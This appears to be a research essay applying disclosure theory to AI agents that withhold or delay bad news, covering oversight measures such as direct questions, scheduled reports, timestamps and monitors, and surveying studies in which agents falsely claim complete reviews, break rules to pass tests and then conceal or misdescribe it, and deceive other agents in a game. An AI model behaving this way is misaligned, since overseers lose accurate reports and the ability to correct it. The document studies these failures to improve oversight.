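Silence protects an agent only because it might mean the agent has found nothing, so the engineer can remove that protection by asking whether it has found anything. Suppose the engineer asks at hour twelve, and the agent may decline to answer but never answers falsely. An agent that has learned nothing says so and is rated 0.5 instead of 0.27. Only agents hiding a finding below 0.27 have a reason to decline, and their findings average 0.13. If the engineer rates a refusal at 0.13, an agent with a finding between 0.13 and 0.27 does better to reveal it. This lowers the average among agents that still decline, and the unraveling continues until no agent gains by hiding a finding.

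Two conditions must hold. First, a "no" must be true. If agents with bad findings also answer "no", the engineer learns no more from that answer than from silence, and the threshold stays at 0.27. Milgrom noticed this weakness in his own sales example. Second, if the agent may refuse to answer, the engineer must treat a refusal as an admission. An engineer who accepts "I haven't finished checking" as a sign of ignorance lets the agent hide bad findings again. If the agent always gives a truthful answer, the second condition is unnecessary.

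If only half of the agents answer truthfully and the other half deny every finding they would rather hide, the share of runs that end with a hidden finding still falls from 23% to 14%. But about half of the "no" answers are false, and the liars now hide every finding below 0.33 because the honest agents have made "no" more believable.

An exception in OpenAI's 2025 rules reproduces the problem. If an honest answer would reveal protected information, such as instructions explicitly marked confidential, the model should answer as if it did not know. OpenAI's reason, which is in line with Dye's theory, is that someone could ask a series of questions and read each refusal as a confirmation. The exception isn't meant for faults in the model's own work. However, the ban on lying is a default that a developer's explicit instructions can override. A contractor who deploys the agent could tell it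 not to discuss defects with the client, and the client would then learn little by asking about them directly.

Asking may also prompt the agent to look for problems, a benefit outside the model. But asking can fail if the agent decides that a known flaw doesn't count as a "problem". That is less likely with a specific question like "Do the totals match in both databases?" than with "Is everything all right?"

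### Reports at set points

The engineer could instead require a report every three hours. An agent that reports fully each time but says nothing in between holds a finding for 1.6 hours on average, compared with 7.9 hours when there is only a single report at the end.

These figures assume that the reports are complete. An agent required to report something can easily write "no problems so far", which again raises the question of whether it is being truthful. It is safer for the engineer to fix the contents in advance, for instance by having the logging software run the same comparison of old and new records every three hours and send the result. The agent then can't choose what to reveal, but the reports will show only the faults that this comparison can detect.

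A fixed comparison also avoids a side effect found in models of firms, where managers stop looking for news shortly before a compulsory report. An agent that reports only what it has learned could likewise delay its checks until just after each report.

Every report that a person has to read is another interruption. OpenAI warns that repeated requests for confirmation may train users to approve everything automatically. Its 2025 rules still require a time limit on every grant of autonomy, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. This guarantees that a person checks in at some point, but they learn nothing if they simply click to continue.

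### Dating the evidence

The logging software can mark each result with the time the agent received it. Without these timestamps, an agent that keeps altering the database could present a comparison that passed at hour three as evidence about the records at hour twelve. Kolb and Zhou's findings suggest that timestamps would prevent this and lead the agent to report good results promptly.

Putting dates on results would not make the agent disclose bad ones promptly. Kolb and Zhou's machine example applies here with hours in place of months. If the database switches between sound and faulty once an hour on average, and the agent's one result arrives after two hours on average, the agent holds back a failed check for about 70 minutes. By then the result is weak evidence of the database's current state, and the reader learns mostly about an earlier version.

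Dates also help graders, who need to know when concealment began if the penalty grows with its length. The date must come from software the agent can't edit. Even then, it shows only when the result reached the agent, so an agent that misread the result would look the same as one that hid it. If graders punish a delay that the date proves, an agent that missed its first chance to report may never report, as a firm might under the securities law that Kremer and colleagues cite.

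### Not relying on the agent's word

An overseer can also look for the fault directly. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that follow an agent's actions as they happen, flag anomalies, and halt the run or alert a person.

In the twelve-hour example, suppose a monitor uncovers a withheld finding after three hours on average. The agent's final threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.42, because the engineer reasons that the monitor would probably have caught a hidden fault by then. The agent volunteers fewer findings, but only 5% of runs end with a hidden finding, compared with 23% without the monitor. An engineer who judged the monitor by how often the agent came forward would wrongly conclude that it had made matters worse.

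Partnership on AI cautions that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly tuned monitor either sends people too many alerts or misses serious failures. It suggests matching the amount of monitoring to the stakes, to how much the agent's design allows it to do, and to whether its actions can be undone. An agent drafting a web page needs little monitoring, but one overwriting a company's billing records needs much more, since a report at hour twelve can't restore data the agent deleted at hour five.

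## What AI agents have been observed to report, and when

To find out whether an agent delays bad news, researchers need to know when it received the evidence and when it told someone in each run. Most experiments on AI agents record neither time. Researchers instead grade the final report, which shows whether the agent disclosed something but not how long it waited. In a few experiments, they ask for reports while the agent is still working, and the results suggest that agents often fail to report even when they have nothing to hide.

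### Progress reports during a task

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested whether agents can correctly report their progress. The first test used τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which an agent operates software and talks to a simulated customer. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or finished.

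The researchers determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the software and checking the software's state. They did this before looking at the agent's tag, so that it could not influence their answer. The software's state does not distinguish the first two stages, so they accepted the tag for either stage until the agent had changed something.

Eleven deployed models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Seven of them gave a tag at least 93% of the time, while the other four gave one at most 10% of the time. Among OpenAI's models that usually gave a tag, the share of correct reports was:

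| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

(GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra often wrapped their tags in extra formatting, which these figures ignore. A strict grader would have rejected every tag from GPT-6 Astra.)

Five models did worst in the middle of the task. Between 82% and 90% of their wrong tags there were for a stage the task had already passed. An agent that had already changed the customer's settings would report that it was still gathering information or about to act. In the remaining errors, the models claimed to have finished before they had.

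Newer models made a different mistake, often tagging a finished task with an earlier stage. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were right 74–100% of the time mid-task but only 48–64% of the time after completion, and all their errors after completion were of this kind. The models may have taken "finished" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. The errors were more common when the agent had passed the customer to a human, or when the customer had not yet said that things were working.

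Wang and colleagues also built StageIF, a test that let them place a reporting point anywhere in a task. It has 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. The model continues from a fixed history, and before it answers, a program determines whether a report is due and what the report should say. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported significantly better at the end of a task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. In the most extreme case, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family reported correctly 98% of the time once the task was done and 3% of the time after one step.

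In StageIF, the mid-task drop came mostly from missing reports. Models either replied without the report or went straight to the next action. Wrong stages accounted for at most 14 percentage points of the results at any checkpoint, but they were the main problem in the customer service tasks.

### Why this looks more like limited ability than strategy

Several of the results are hard to explain as concealment, though an overseer who noticed only that reports went missing mid-task might suspect it. The stage of a task is not bad news, and in StageIF the models were continuing work that a script had done, so an accurate report could not reflect badly on them. When agents named the wrong stage, they mostly understated their progress, whereas an agent protecting its rating would overstate it.

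The follow-up tests support the same conclusion. Telling the models the correct stage closed at most a sixth of the gap between the middle and the end. Asking them to report a fixed word instead of the stage did not generally close it either, even though a fixed word reveals nothing that anyone could want to hide. A reminder at the end of the instructions helped by at most 9 points. Yet when a reporting instruction applied only to the final reply, the models followed it 99% of the time. They seem to have trouble stopping to report while there is still something to do, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to know why.

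One result fits this explanation less well. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was just as unfinished. These claims could be self-serving, or the agents could have been reporting that their own part was over.

The study measures timing only by showing at which stages reports are present and correct. It does not measure how long an agent holds a finding before reporting it, because the agent has no finding to hold. The study still matters for the theory, because when some agents report unreliably, a strategic agent's silence is less suspicious. In the twelve-hour example, an agent protecting its rating hides any quality below 0.38 at hour six. If half of all agents never report mid-task, whatever they have found, the engineer has another innocent explanation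 for silence, and that threshold rises to 0.45.

### Raising obstacles

An agent that lacks a detail it needs can ask for it, guess or give up. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) added 1,131 obstacles to 300 database and software tasks. The obstacles included missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a simulated human questions, but the simulated human gave the missing information only if the question addressed one of the obstacles. An agent had to resolve every obstacle in a task to complete it.

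Agents mostly discover the obstacles while working. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 63% of the obstacles when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

| Model | Database obstacles raised | Database tasks solved, all details given / had to ask | Software obstacles raised | Software tasks solved, all details given / had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
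| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15% | 87% / 5% | 26% | 72% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 23% | 86% / 17% | 31% | 64% / 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 89% / 34% | 38% | 88% / 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 91% / 38% | 36% | 69% / 12% |

A task counts as solved here if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts. These models are from early 2026 or earlier, and later ones may ask more readily.

The models were silent for different reasons. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions, while Claude often noticed. In 45% of the failures that Elfeki and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted the work anyway. That is closer to withholding, although Claude had little to gain from it, since asking a question would have helped it finish.

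Training can reduce an agent's failure to ask about obstacles. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, by rewarding each question that addressed an obstacle and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. They added a final reward for the share of obstacles it had uncovered. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself. But the reward also encouraged the model to ask, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger incentive to ask about gaps it could already detect.

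HiL-Bench records whether an agent reported an obstacle, but not how long after encountering it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closer to measuring delay. It gives coding agents a fault they cannot get past, identifies when they have enough evidence to know this, and counts the fruitless calls they make afterwards, with and without a tool for handing the problem over. It also detects when agents hand over too early. A long delay on this measure could still come from an honest attempt at repair or from slowness to recognise the problem.

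### What final reports leave out

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as a code repository or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's memory limit, and the instructions did not encourage cheating. The researchers used the log to check which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

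Even by that generous standard, agents left out at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, in 27% it did not mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted the gap. The misleading share, which combines the first two groups, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

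The instructions had asked each agent to explain how it scoped its review, so these agents gave misleading accounts in answer to a direct request. Asking directly reveals bad news only if the answer is true, and in half of the incomplete reviews the answer was false. Disclosure theory does not describe those runs, because in it a sender may withhold information but not lie. Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. The evidence was in each agent's own records, but an agent can lose track of what it has read. The study did not ask for earlier reports, so it covers only the content of final ones.

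Training can also leave a model silent about its failures without giving it a motive for silence. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had learned to admit failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles and trained it further, rewarding only correct answers. They repeated this training 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer rounded intermediate results moved that share between 19% and 85%.

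Ten of the 20 models admitted more than the starting model and ten admitted less. If training had steadily favoured concealment, admissions should have declined in all 20. Use of a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question", drifted just as widely when nothing in training determined it.

Feng and colleagues did find one way that training discourages models from admitting failure. Admissions appear in failed attempts, and training makes everything in a failed attempt less likely, including the admission. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. A developer could therefore end up with a model that hides its failures without ever having rewarded it for hiding them. The main experiments used very small models, although the variation persisted in one several times larger. The experiments measured whether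 a model admitted a failure at the end of an attempt, so they don't show whether models delay admissions.

The format of a conversation also affects whether agents report errors. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) finds that an agent is more likely to name and reject a wrong claim when it appears to come from someone else than when the same words appear in the agent's own reasoning. The agent often works out the right answer without flagging the error, which would look much like concealment to an overseer.

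### Final reports after breaking a rule

Three studies from late 2026 examine what agents report after they have broken a rule to complete a task. The agents in these runs had something to hide, unlike those in the tests of progress reports.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models short programming tasks in which one automatic test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by breaking the rules. Two Claude models never did this, while the other five did it in 467 of 600 runs. Two AI judges then read the agents' reasoning and reports, and a finding counted only if both agreed.

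In 97% of the 467 runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the instructions. In 34%, it recognised the conflict but left it out of the report or misdescribed the work. This share was 82% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and zero for Kimi K3. Gemini accounts for more than half of these cases, and without it the overall share would be 18%.

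This is better evidence of withholding than anything in the progress-report tests, because it shows that the agents knew. In 35% of the runs, the agent considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice, but this did not reliably lead to concealment. Kimi K3 considered it most often, in 72% of its runs, and disclosed the conflict at least partly every time.

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, ran the same kind of task on 44 versions of six model families. Agents broke the rules in 1,700 of 2,640 runs. A keyword search suggested that 73% of reports from honest runs mentioned the conflict, compared with 19% from the rest. A human coder checked a sample and found that the search had missed many disclosures. The corrected estimates are about 83% and 51%, though the second is uncertain (confidence interval 38% to 65%).

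Part of the gap between 83% and 51% may have a cause other than guilt. An honest agent has to explain why its work fails a test, while an agent that broke the rules hands over work that passes, so the user has no reason to ask. An agent can also mention the faulty test without confessing, by describing the conflict but not how it dealt with it.

In Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agents worked in simulated organisations where the only way to complete the assignment was to break a workplace rule. The study covers 12 open models and 13,968 runs. An AI judge examined the final reports from 178 runs in which an agent broke a rule after instructions to keep going until the task was done:

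| Final report | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely stated that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Disclosure theory explains silence, but the agents rarely stayed silent. Those that did not confess mostly lied or gave a vague account. The vague reports resemble the labels of Grossman's apple seller. According to the theory, readers should assume the worst about a vague report, but that works only if they know the agent has something to disclose.

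The three disclosure rates look similar, but they measure different things:

| Study | Rule-breaking runs | Disclosed | What counts as disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and Nti | 467 | 55% (30% clearly) | Explaining the conflict at least partly |
| Ozer and colleagues | 1,700 | About 51% | Mentioning the conflict |
| Lee and colleagues | 178 judged | 38% | Saying that the action broke a rule |

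The first two are not independent, because the study of 44 versions reuses 420 runs from the earlier one. The 38% gives models that seldom broke rules more weight than a random sample of violations would, because the judge saw a limited number of runs from each model. Those models also disclosed violations more often. The six that broke rules least each did so in most of their judged runs, while the other six each did so in one to nine of their 19 or 20.

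Ozer and colleagues find a similar pattern across versions: those that broke the rules less also disclosed more. In honest runs, the keyword search found disclosure in 55% of reports from versions released before July 2026 and in 87% of reports from later versions. Differences between versions explained 44% of the variation in rule-breaking, while the task and the pressure on the agent together explained 5%. A result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to how its successor behaves.

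None of the three studies measures timing. In the programming tasks, the agent's only message to the user was the final report. In the simulated organisations, the user had left and the agent could not send requests to colleagues. The agents therefore had almost no way to own up early.

Ozer and Nti also tried telling agents that the written instructions took priority, that they should leave the faulty test failing and explain why, and that reporting such a conflict was acceptable. With this guidance, no agent broke the rules in any of the 280 runs. We would expect this if agents had been avoiding a report that might count as failure. But the guidance also told them exactly what to do, so it may have worked simply by removing the ambiguity.

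### When others know that someone is informed

According to disclosure theory, a sender can withhold information more safely when others are unsure whether it has any. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) comes close to testing this with AI agents. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which earn points and one of which loses them. One agent knows which room loses points and can tell the others, stay silent or mislead them. In the basic version, the others do not know that anyone is informed.

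Across eight models, the informed agent deceived the others in 73% of runs, where deception includes both staying silent and steering someone towards the bad room. The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew, without saying which. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. It stayed high for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6.

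The direction fits the theory, because once the others know that someone is informed, they no longer take silence for ignorance and can press for an answer. But the agents in this game can lie, and the number of runs with false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge rose from one to 42. In 39 of those, the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked, which Dye's model does not allow.

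The game differs from the theory in other ways. The informed agent cannot prove what it knows, and in the basic version honest warnings were often not believed. The instructions describe the information as secret and tell every agent to maximise its score, so withholding the information is part of playing well. The informed agent has its information from the start, so the game cannot show whether it would wait.

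### An experiment that would test for chosen delay

Two searches of the arXiv preprint server in late 2026 found no experiment that gives language models a disclosure game with hidden arrival times, though such work may exist elsewhere. The nearest design is MixTalk, from *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026). One model describes a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car to another, which can check some of the statements at a cost. The sender may leave things out, as in disclosure theory, but it knows everything at the beginning and sends only one message, so the game can't show when a model would choose to disclose.

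The twelve-hour task could be adapted to test whether an agent chooses to delay disclosure. At a random hour, the logging software would give the agent a signed result that scored the quality of its work from 0 to 1. The agent could forward the result at any time but could not alter it. A program would act as the overseer and rate the agent every hour, using the value the theory assigns to silence until it received a result. The agent would know that its rating counted throughout the run.

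Several details would rule out innocent reasons for a late report. The meaning of the result would be plain, so the agent could not easily overlook it. The agent would be unable to repair the work, and it could forward the result with one command, without interrupting anyone. The twelve hours could run on a simulated clock, as in Unfinished-Bench, where waiting moves the time forward.

The explanations then predict different reporting times. With an average arrival time of six hours, they are:

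| Result arrives | Chosen delay, quality 0.3 | Chosen delay, quality 0.8 | Agent takes an hour to report anything | Agent saves everything for the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Hour 10.2 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 12 |
| Hour 6 | Hour 10.2 | Hour 6 | Hour 7 | Hour 12 |
| Hour 11 | Hour 11 | Hour 11 | Hour 12 | Hour 12 |

An agent that delays by choice reports a bad result at an hour that depends on the result, regardless of how long the agent has had it. A slow agent reports good and bad results alike a fixed time after they arrive. Real agents are unlikely to report at exactly hour 10.2. To show deliberate delay, it would be enough to find that they report bad results later than good ones, and that the extra delay grows as the results get worse.

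The most informative comparison would be with runs in which the overseer can see when the result arrived. Under the theory, an agent would then have no reason to wait, but one that is merely slow or forgetful would report as late as before. In a further condition, the rating would not depend on the result. If hiding the arrival time raised the share of bad results still unreported at some fixed hour from 30% to 50%, a little over 90 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference.

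*SentinelBench* (2026) shows that this kind of timing is practical. It has agents watch for scripted events and compares when each event occurs with when the agent finishes its task. The same measurement on neutral news would show how quickly a model reports when it has no reason to wait. Any delay the model chose would add to that baseline.

The researchers should run the test both as an explicit game and as ordinary work with implicit incentives. The game would show whether a model can work out that waiting is to its advantage, and the ordinary task would show whether it waits without prompting. Casey and colleagues warn that a model may weigh the consequences of deception less when it believes it is playing a game. The researchers should also test several versions of each model and, where a developer can manage it, several trainings of the same version. Given the spread that Feng and colleagues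 found, a delay that appears in one trained copy might not appear in another.
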